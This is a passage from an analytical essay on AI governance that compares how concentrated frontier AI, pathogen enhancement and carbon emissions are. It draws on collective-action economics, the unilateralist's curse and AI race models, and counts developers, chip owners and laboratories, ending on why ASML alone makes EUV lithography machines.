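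Critics sometimes call compute controls both ineffective and oppressive. Both can be true, because a rule can restrict universities while smugglers evade it. But critics who think that controlling chips gives little control over AI cannot consistently claim that it would also give a government overwhelming power over AI. The danger of such power is greatest if the chokepoint is as strong as its advocates say.

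### Whether narrow rules would stay narrow

Defenders of compute controls can reply that governments need only a few limited rules. MIRI's draft, for example, would leave people free to run existing models. Gomes supports open weights and still proposes controls built into chips, beginning with three rules:

1. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, which would prevent unauthorised copying.
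3. Chips would report their compliance at intervals, and a chip that failed to report would lose some of its capability.

Gomes adds safeguards against abuse. Several parties would have to approve any enforcement action, tamper-evident logs would record it, and civil society groups could challenge it. Each mandate would expire unless governments renewed it. The verification standard would be open so no single manufacturer or country controlled it, though companies could keep their chip designs private. The chips could confirm that a run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or its data.

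This would answer part of the objection. A public standard makes hidden surveillance harder, and requiring signatures from several parties stops one government from switching off a rival's chips by itself. These measures give less protection if the parties agree. The United States and China, for example, might both want to keep other countries from catching up. If every party must sign, any of them can also block action against its own violations. Open standards let outsiders check how a chip enforces a rule, but the negotiating parties still write the rule.

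The proposed rules are also more restrictive than they look. Gomes claims that they do not restrict how anyone deploys a model, but his second rule would tie the most capable models to approved machines. Nobody could then download such a model and run it freely, which is the main benefit he sees in open weights. The penalty for missed reports would let the authorities weaken chips they do not own. Gomes acknowledges that the private verification of very large training runs is still a research problem, and that older chips would operate outside the system for years.

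The reply that rules can be narrow is hardest to defend over long periods. Barnett expects the limits to tighten as algorithms improve, so a rule that begins with a few thousand-chip clusters could reach laboratories, universities and eventually individuals. An expiry date lets legislators end the controls, but it may also end the halt before researchers have solved the safety problem. The reply is therefore convincing for a register of chips or a record of large training runs over a few years. It is much weaker for a halt that has to last for decades, because the faster the advantage erodes, the more intrusive the controls must become to preserve it.

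### Where the parties disagree

The disagreements come down to nine questions:

1. Does having fewer actors lower the risk? Barnett wants governments to keep the supply chain narrow so that they can monitor it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that relying on a few points of control makes failure more damaging.
2. How many actors does each field have at the same layer of its supply chain? Ball's comparison of AI software with laboratory equipment does not settle this.
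3. Which chokepoint is harder to get round? MIRI relies on chips and the machines that print them, while Ball relies on DNA synthesis and its equipment.
4. Can governments enforce limits on chips? Gomes takes smuggling as a sign that restrictions push activity out of sight, whereas Barnett takes it as a reason to track chips more closely.
5. Are the costs of dangerous work falling faster in AI or in biology? Cheaper training would undermine the controls that Barnett wants, and cheaper laboratory equipment would undermine those that Ball wants.
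6. How quickly do capabilities spread? Narayanan and Kapoor put public models a few months behind the frontier at most, which would leave little time for the preparations that Toner wants.
7. Is climate change really the harder case? These critics barely discuss it, and the answer may depend on whether one counts the users of fuel or its producers.
8. Will a small group of producers accept restraint? Gomes cites the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals as evidence that controls can begin with new production and tolerate old stock for years. That says little about whether AI companies would agree to begin.
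9. Which danger would concentrated control reduce, and which would it increase? Barnett fears a model that nobody can contain. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about people and companies using AI for their own ends, and think that spreading access to it is often the better defence.

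## When a smaller number of actors lowers risk

The idea that fewer actors mean less risk has a basis in economics. A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, meaning that nobody can exclude others from the benefit and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Each beneficiary is therefore tempted to free-ride by letting others provide it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that this temptation grows with the size of the group, because each member receives a smaller fraction of the total benefit.

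Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would benefit the world by $3 billion. In a world of two equal countries, each would gain $1.5 billion, so either would come out ahead even if it paid the whole cost. In a world of ten, each would gain only $300 million, so none would pay alone. The political scientist Ostrom quotes Olson's conclusion that self-interested people will not act for their common good unless the group is "quite small" or something, such as coercion, makes them.

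In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett gives another reason why fewer actors can lower risk, which applies to states. There is no world government to force states to keep an agreement, so they keep it only if breaking it would bring a punishment that hurts them and that the others would actually carry out. Two countries that share a lake can each promise to cut pollution as long as the other does. The threat is believable because if one cheats, the other is better off polluting again too. With many countries the threat is weaker, because those who resumed polluting to punish one cheat would mostly harm themselves. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, other countries went ahead with it anyway.

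This reasoning favours an AI agreement led by the United States and China, since neither would want to hold back while the other raced. But if one country broke the agreement, the other would have to restart the activity both feared in order to carry out its threat to retaliate. A lake can recover from a season of pollution, whereas Barnett rates building a dangerous AI model as almost impossible to reverse.

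### Total effort, weakest links and mutual restraint

Olson's argument fits climate change well, because the harm depends on the sum of everyone's emissions. If twenty equal emitters caused all the warming and nineteen stopped, emissions would fall by 95%. The world could limit climate change without the cooperation of Monaco or Montenegro, as Anomaly (2009) points out in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*.

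Preventing a laboratory-made pandemic is what economists call a weakest-link problem, because the least careful member determines the result. If nineteen of twenty laboratories keep a contagious pathogen contained and one lets it out, the world can still have a pandemic. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the eradication of smallpox as an example, since it needed every country's cooperation. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and according to the essay, the world probably could not repeat the achievement under such conditions.

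One advantage of a weakest-link problem is that nobody can free-ride successfully, because a member who shirks lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out this reasoning and later tested it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people free-rode least when the lowest contribution set the result and most when the highest contribution did. Laboratories therefore have good reasons to contain their pathogens, but they can still have accidents, and each additional laboratory is another place where one can happen.

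An agreement not to train dangerous AI models is an example of what Barrett's *Why cooperate?* calls mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do". As with laboratory leaks, a single violation could cause the harm. But a company that trains a forbidden model gets a product and a lead over its rivals, while a laboratory gains nothing from a leak. The incentives that help with laboratory containment are therefore missing, at least for a company that thinks its own model will be safe.

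More actors are better when the outcome depends on the most successful effort, as when the world needs one vaccine, or one reliable method of keeping AI systems under control, that everybody can then use. If each team has an independent 10% chance of finding such a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% with two teams and 41% with five. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that restrictions would leave safety research to a few companies is strongest in these cases. But the experiments suggest that each team will also be tempted to wait for another to do the work.

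### The chance that somebody acts

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a mathematical reason to worry about large numbers of actors. In one of their examples, any of twenty nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. Even if all twenty mean well, the most optimistic nation decides for everyone, and the more nations there are, the more likely it is that the most optimistic one is badly wrong.

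To put this into a formula, Bostrom and colleagues suppose that an action has a true value V\*, which is negative. Each of N actors estimates this value with a random error and acts if the estimate comes out positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. An actor then wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), the chance that the error is large enough to turn a negative value into a positive estimate. Each actor refrains with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one acts is:

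P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the action has a value of −1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty. If the action is twice as harmful, with a value of −2, the chance with twenty actors falls to 37%, because each actor is less likely to misjudge a very harmful action.

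The last step of the derivation holds regardless of why people act, whether out of greed, out of malice or by accident, provided that they are independent and equally likely to act. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates for any real field.

| Chance that each actor acts | Number of actors | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 50 | 39.5% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 95% |
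| 50% | 5 | 97% |

The first two rows support the argument that having fewer actors lowers risk. If every actor is equally likely to act, five actors are about one-eighth as likely as fifty to produce a disaster. But five actors who each have a 50% chance of acting are slightly more dangerous than 30,000 who each have a 0.01% chance. It would take about 34,700 of the more cautious actors to match them. Even with only two reckless actors instead of five, there would still be a 75% chance that at least one acts.

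Propensity matters a great deal in comparing AI with biology. Frontier AI companies are trying to build the most capable systems they can, whereas almost no biologist wants to cause a pandemic. The companies do not want a catastrophe either, but if the systems they are trying to build are dangerous, each company's p is the chance that it succeeds before anybody knows how to make them safe. For nearly all biologists, p is the chance of an accident or a serious misjudgement.

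Having few actors can even be a sign that those actors are highly inclined to act. Bostrom and colleagues consider settling disputes by a vote among those able to act, but note that the vote might be skewed because people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Similarly, a company that thought frontier AI too dangerous would probably not have spent billions of dollars on chips, so the short list of developers leaves out many of the people who would have refused.

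Having few actors helps most if it makes their propensity to act easier to change. To bring the overall risk down to 4.9%, a regulator would have to cut each of the five reckless actors' chance of acting fifty-fold, from 50% to 1%. For the 30,000 cautious actors, the cut would have to be sixty-fold, from 0.01% to about 0.00017%. These cuts are proportionally similar, but five companies are easier to supervise, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue. But the companies may not agree with the government's aim, whereas most of the 30,000 people already do.

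The same formula applies to repeated risks. If each actor has a 1% chance of acting every year, the chance that somebody acts is 39.5% for both five actors over ten years and fifty actors in one year. A few developers could therefore pose a large risk over the decades that MIRI thinks a halt might have to last.

### When one actor can say no

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify, and the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, who can each veto a resolution. If each country independently has an 80% chance of ratifying a worthwhile treaty, the treaty has a 64% chance of success when it needs two countries and a 33% chance when it needs five. This supports the case that AI is easier to govern, as long as two governments are enough.

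Bostrom and colleagues also suggest how to reduce the danger without reducing the number of actors. Under their "principle of conformity", people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can demand stronger evidence before acting. In another of the paper's examples, where the typical error is again 1, two actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate exceeds 0.54, and four actors do best with a threshold of 1. They can also hold a majority vote and abide by it. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause ended in February 1975 at a conference in Asilomar, California, where they agreed on guidelines.

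This may be hard to repeat in AI. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) observe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that such agreements rely on professional rewards and punishments, so they cannot restrain people whose rewards come from elsewhere. A company that expects large profits from a new model has less reason than a university scientist to worry about colleagues' disapproval.

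Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. By their principle, Daniel Ellsberg probably should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, since most people with access to them would presumably have objected. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses the concession against them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may once have been too strong. The essay's objection is persuasive for leaks and unpopular scientific ideas, but much weaker for a release that nobody can undo, because one bad decision could outweigh many good ones.

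### Racing to build the first AI

The unilateralist's curse does not require any rivalry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, study what happens when teams cut safety to win a race. Their model has five assumptions:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
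- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI.
- That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that drops all its precautions raises its score by 1. If µ is 1, that gain equals the whole difference that capability makes between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If µ is 6, the gain is only a sixth of that difference, so capability usually decides the race.

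Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth se to the team, because its own AI would be worth s and a rival's equally safe AI would be worth s(1 − e). But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives:

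s = µ/(en)

When µ is at least as large as en, all teams take full precautions. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Because e and n are multiplied together, halving e, the hostility between teams, reduces the risk exactly as much as halving n, the number of teams.

The results change when the teams know more. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to an enmity of 0.5.

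| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

In most of these cases, extra teams raise the risk or leave it unchanged. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead over the next team allows. The average lead with n teams is µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. With µ = 6, it is 2 for two teams and 1 for five.

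The exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Strong teams then take full precautions, and only weak teams take risks. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows, so the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. Once teams know their own capability, publishing everyone's can make the race safer, as at µ = 1 in the table, or more dangerous, as at µ = 6.

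This complicates Sastry and colleagues' case for giving governments visibility into AI development. If companies reported large training runs and the government published the details, each company would learn how close its rivals were. A regulator could avoid this by keeping the reports confidential, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. Their main advice is to reduce enmity and encourage teams to merge.

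Emery‑Xu and colleagues reach a related conclusion about uncertainty through a different argument. A state or company that does not know whether it will win a race has a reason to support limits that protect the losers. As it becomes more confident of winning, it may want fewer limits, or prefer rules that keep newcomers out. On this view, governments would agree on restraint more easily before a clear leader emerges.

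The model's result depends largely on its assumptions that the first AI decides everything, every team has to race, no government can intervene, and a team knows how to be perfectly safe if it chooses to be. Under these assumptions, a single team would have no reason to cut safety and would cause no disaster. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, by contrast, a lone actor can still make a terrible mistake. Whether merging all the AI companies into one would lower risk depends on which danger is greater, competition or the misjudgement of a developer with no rivals.

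### Correlated decisions, changing numbers and unequal power

The formula for N independent actors can be wrong when actors influence one another or respond to the same events. AI companies, for example, hire from the same pool of researchers and compete for the same investors. If fifty actors with a 1% chance of acting always made the same decision, the chance that at least one acted would be 1%, not the 39.5% the formula gives. In a less extreme case, every actor might have a 2% chance of acting in half of years and no chance in the other half. Each actor's average chance would still be 1%, but the average chance that at least one of the fifty acts in a year would be 32%.

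Correlation can also make things worse. If one company's release persuades four others to follow, the world gets five dangerous systems instead of one. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the same paper, points out that if people tend to overestimate an action's value, even a single actor may be likely to take that action when it is very harmful. But if an action is so obviously terrible that nobody could misjudge it, no number of well-meaning actors will take it by mistake.

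The number of actors may also change. Suppose that five actors each have a 1% chance per year of acting. The chance that at least one has acted after five years is 22%. If the number of actors instead doubles each year, reaching 80 in the fifth year, the chance rises to 79%. The current number of actors is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a technology that is spreading quickly.

Finally, some actors are more likely than others to cause a disaster. If a thousand actors each have a 0.01% chance of causing one and another actor has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 28%. Removing half of the thousand would reduce this only to 24%, whereas stopping the reckless actor would reduce it to 9.5%. A regulator who can identify that actor does not need the number of actors to be small.

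It also matters whether anyone has power over the reckless actor. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that cooperation on AI may be easier than it was on nuclear weapons because companies, which lead AI development, are subject to domestic and foreign law in a way that states are not. They expect that governments may try to catch up with companies as they notice the gap. They also find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If governments took over frontier AI development, there might be fewer actors than there are today, but each would be much harder to stop.

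## How many actors can build frontier AI, alter pathogens or drive emissions

The formula for the chance that somebody acts includes N, the number of actors, which can be counted in several ways in each field. A fair comparison sets a threshold, counts the organisations that could meet it on their own, and then varies the threshold to see how the count changes. For AI, a convenient threshold is the score of the best model available a year earlier. For biology, it is the ability to make a virus that could cause a pandemic, and for climate, it is a minimum share of the world's emissions.

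### Developers near the frontier

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one measure of a language model's ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In mid-June 2026 the highest score was 161.3, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A year earlier it was 147.1, for OpenAI's o3. By June 2026 at least nine developers had matched or beaten o3's score, five of them American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and four Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai). The true number may be higher, because the index omits developers whose models have no score.

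The count depends heavily on how far behind the leader a developer may be.

| Maximum lag, June 2026 | Score needed | Model that set it | Developers that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 157.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 2: OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Six months | 154.7 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 3: also Google DeepMind |
| One year | 147.1 | o3 | At least 9: also Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai |
| About two years | 130.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | At least 10: also Mistral, of France |

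Small differences in these scores mean little. Meta's Muse Spark missed the six-month line by less than 0.2 points, but Epoch AI's uncertainty range for that model is 151 to 162. The one-year count is a little firmer, because seven of the nine developers, all but xAI and DeepSeek, clear that line even at the bottom of their ranges.

The threshold also rises over time. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the threshold, the best score of a year earlier, had risen to 150.0, set by GPT-5. Seven of the nine companies meet it with models released by June, but xAI and DeepSeek would need newer ones to stay on the list. The leading companies also overtake each other much faster than they used to. GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just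 over three months.

Only a handful of developers, all of them American, are within six months of the frontier, but more than a handful are within a year, mainly because of Chinese companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure of five to ten firms covers only the United States. The Chinese companies also got this close on far less money. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

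Three of the four Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish the weights of the models that put them on the list. Alibaba has published weights for earlier models but keeps its best one on its own servers. None of the five American developers has an open model that scores high enough for the list, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reaches only 140.6. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 152.7, higher than any model before Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. On this index, the best open model was therefore about seven months behind the best closed one. An agreement without DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai would not cover the developers whose listed models anybody can copy.

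### Developers above a compute threshold

A regulator would probably count differently, by asking who has trained a model above a compute threshold. In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's line for its strictest duties. They came from 12 developers:

- Seven were American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection.
- Three were Chinese: ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai.
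- One was French, Mistral, and one was Saudi, the oil company Aramco.

These are estimates, because many developers do not disclose their training compute. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, Epoch AI can calculate the compute fairly directly. Otherwise it fits a curve relating compute to test scores for models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. When Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known figure for one model at a time, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The count is sensitive to errors of that size, since doubling the threshold to 2 × 10^25 FLOP would remove Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia, leaving eight developers. Epoch AI also could not rule out that another 22 models were above 10^25 FLOP.

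At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the list of developers shrinks to two or three. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above that threshold. Whether OpenAI qualifies depends on the estimate used. The mid-2025 list gives GPT-4.5 as 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while Epoch AI's more recent model table gives 3.8 × 10^26, about six times as much. Anthropic qualifies only through Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for that model speculative.

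Training compute is also a rough guide to which developers are near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just below the EU's 10^25 threshold and less than half as much as GPT-4. Yet V4-Pro scores 149.7 on the capabilities index, compared with 125.8 for GPT-4. A count based on the threshold would include OpenAI for GPT-4, built in 2023, but leave out DeepSeek in 2026 if it were judged by V4-Pro alone. Grok 4 is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it only ties with o3 on the index.

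Forecasters expect these counts to rise steeply. Epoch AI projects around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The number of developers to supervise should grow more slowly, because one company can train many models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on the 2025 list.

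### Owners and users of AI chips

Chip owners can also stop a training run, and they are a somewhat different group of companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total peak speed, although chips rarely reach their peak speeds in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.

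The same publication put Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, but left out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Later in April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch AI then added smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data (*Changelog*, 2026). It more recently estimated, from customs records and domestic production, that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The rise from 5% to 10% is probably due more to changes in what Epoch AI counted than to sudden growth in China's supply.

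Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers had at their disposal in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
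| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (xAI's current name) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or about 30% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI gives for the whole world. Epoch AI says, more cautiously, that the five developers probably use less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Only Google and Meta are among both the five big owners and the five big developers, so the two lists contain eight companies in total.

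Five companies own most of the world's chips, but an actor with far fewer could also train a large model. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, someone with 10,000 H100s, about 0.05% of the world total, could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days and one of 10^26 FLOP in less than four months. Real clusters fall well short of full speed, but even at a third of it the smaller run would take only five weeks. The middle estimate for chips smuggled into China would be enough for 66 clusters of that size, if anyone could gather them in one place.

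Barnett notes that most AI compute is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to find, but he expects the number of chips outside them to grow unless governments intervene. Even a small untracked share of a very large stock could be enough for a dangerous training run. The owners' 71% therefore matters most for stopping the largest runs, and much less for stopping a run of a fixed size.

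### Laboratories that could alter a dangerous pathogen

The most visible biological facilities are the maximum-containment (biosafety level 4) laboratories. Several dozen operate in more than twenty countries, and many belong to governments. Their cost and visibility make it tempting to treat them as the equivalent of frontier AI developers.

But a laboratory's safety equipment is a poor guide to whether its staff are making pathogens more dangerous. Many level 4 laboratories diagnose diseases or test vaccines and never enhance pathogens. The best-known enhancement work, which became public in 2011, took place in level 3 laboratories with extra precautions. Two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. A list of level 4 sites would have missed them, much as a threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses DeepSeek's V4-Pro.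 There are thousands of level 3 laboratories, and most of them don't enhance pathogens either.

The relevant comparison with AI developers is the number of laboratories that enhance potential pandemic pathogens, but no international register lists them. Any count would also depend on what qualifies as enhancement, which can be hard to decide, as the reviews required under the American funding ban show. Few virologists do such work, so the number is probably far below that of biosafety level 3 laboratories, but it could be larger or smaller than the number of frontier AI developers.

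### People who could make a virus

A much larger figure often cited in debates about biosecurity comes from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He estimated in testimony to a US Senate committee that about 30,000 people in the world have the skills to assemble a pandemic-capable virus from scratch. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), who repeat the estimate in *Competitive Compliance*, expect the number could rise dramatically as DNA synthesis becomes cheaper and AI tools make the work easier.

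Hovde and colleagues give the estimate without their reasoning, in a paper that argues for mandatory screening of DNA orders, so it is best read as an informed order of magnitude. It may be too high because the work takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by working beside someone who already has it. Scholars of past weapons programmes have often found this harder to acquire than information. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists but failed in its attempts at biological weapons. People also need to know which virus could cause a pandemic, and being able to assemble one does not teach them that. On the other hand, Aum worked before laboratories could routinely order long stretches of DNA, and commercial services now do some of what once took years of practice.

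Such an error would greatly change the estimated risk. If each skilled person had the 0.01% chance of acting used in the earlier illustration, the chance that at least one acts would be 95% with 30,000 people, 63% with 10,000 and 26% with 3,000. The number of people who would want to cause a pandemic is even harder to estimate than the number who could.

Comparing these 30,000 people with the nine AI developers would be misleading, because the developers are organisations. A closer match is the number of people able to do the research that makes AI models more capable. Scher and colleagues put that at thousands or tens of thousands, the same order of magnitude as Esvelt's estimate. Barnett thinks so few researchers can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to hire the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

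AI researchers depend on a few chip suppliers, whereas thousands of universities and companies can provide the laboratory and materials a skilled virologist needs. AI researchers' dependence on so few suppliers is a stronger reason than the number of experts to think AI is relatively easy to govern.

### States and households that drive emissions

Emitting carbon dioxide takes no rare capability, so counting the actors that drive emissions means ranking them by how much they emit, and the count depends on the cutoff. China produces a little under a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, the United States about an eighth and India about a twelfth. Together these three produce slightly more than half, and they are the only states above 5%, though Russia is just short of it. About fifteen states are above 1%.

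At the other end are more than a billion road vehicles and about two billion households. Between them and the states are the businesses that burn fuel on a large scale, including thousands of power stations and several hundred refineries. A power station's owner can close it, and some stations emit millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but each accounts for a tiny fraction of the world total. Counting the companies that extract the carbon gives a shorter list, which makes climate look more like AI.

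AI is more concentrated than carbon emissions, but the gap is smaller when one compares states than when one compares a few AI companies with billions of drivers. Five companies own 71% of AI compute, while China, the United States, India, the European Union and Russia produce about two thirds of fossil carbon dioxide. About 82% of AI compute has gone to the United States and China, which account for about 45% of emissions. It would take about twenty states to cover 82% of emissions.

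Authority over emissions is still harder to use than authority over training runs. The Chinese government has formal authority over nearly a third of global emissions, but to eliminate them it would have to replace power stations, steelworks and heating systems across the country.

### Which counts can be compared

The table shows the organisations in each of the three supply chains and the people able to do the work. Figures without a source are rounded and refer to the mid-2020s.

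| Field | Input makers | Developers or operators | End users | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | One maker of EUV machines; one dominant maker of leading chips | At least 9 developers within a year of the frontier; 12 with models above 10^25 FLOP; thousands or tens of thousands of skilled researchers | About a billion people use OpenAI's products alone | Epoch AI, 2026 (9 developers); Epoch AI, 2025 (12 developers); Scher and colleagues, 2025 (researchers); Epoch AI, 2026 (users) |
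| Biology | About four firms with much of the bulk DNA market, and dozens of specialists | Several dozen level 4 laboratories; an unknown number that enhance pathogens; about 30,000 people able to assemble a virus | Anyone who holds the organism; no count | Hovde and colleagues, 2026 (DNA firms and skilled people) |
| Climate | Coal, oil and gas producers | Thousands of power stations and several hundred refineries | More than a billion vehicles and about two billion households | Rounded totals |

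Some entries in the same column match better than others. The makers of EUV machines and the DNA companies are a reasonable pair because both sell something a developer needs, although a biologist has more ways to do without it. AI developers within a year of the frontier can fairly be compared with laboratories that enhance pathogens, the only entry without a good estimate. Skilled AI researchers can fairly be compared with people able to assemble a virus, though the researchers also need the chips.

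Level 4 laboratories are not a good comparison for AI developers, because having containment equipment is not evidence that a laboratory makes anything dangerous. Power stations are not comparable to either group, because each causes only a small part of the total harm. A billion chatbot users also differ from a billion drivers, because almost every driver adds to warming, while a chatbot user adds to the risk of a catastrophe only by trying to misuse a model that is capable enough to help.

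## EUV lithography and DNA synthesis screening as chokepoints

ASML and the companies that make DNA to order are few enough for a government to supervise, but that alone does not make them chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that all users must pass and that few suppliers control, and real supply chains only come close to this. Five tests help to judge how close:

1. Supplier share: how much of the world's supply comes from the companies that a government would regulate?
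2. Substitutes: can a buyer who is refused get the same result in another way, and at what cost?
3. Time to rebuild: how long would another country or company need to set up an equivalent supply?
4. Visibility of use: can a regulator tell what buyers are doing with the item?
5. Closeness to harm: how many more steps lie between the item and the damage?

Whether buyers can get around a control depends on the supplier's market share, the available substitutes and how long it would take to rebuild the capability elsewhere. A control is better at separating dangerous work from ordinary work when the use of the controlled product is visible and the product is closely tied to the dangerous work.

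### Why only ASML sells EUV machines

A chip factory prints circuits by projecting a pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 or 248 nanometres (billionths of a metre), according to TrendForce (2025). EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

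EUV light is hard to make and steer. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* explains that ASML's machines fire a powerful laser at tiny droplets of molten metal. The droplets turn into a plasma so hot that it emits EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, which take months to produce and align, according to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

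ASML needed decades to develop EUV machines and the supply chain for them. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) counts more than 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 ASML suppliers. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin commercial production with EUV until 2019. They spent much of that time working with ASML to make the machines reliable enough for a factory. Nikon and Canon, which dominated lithography before ASML did, never managed to produce a commercial EUV machine.

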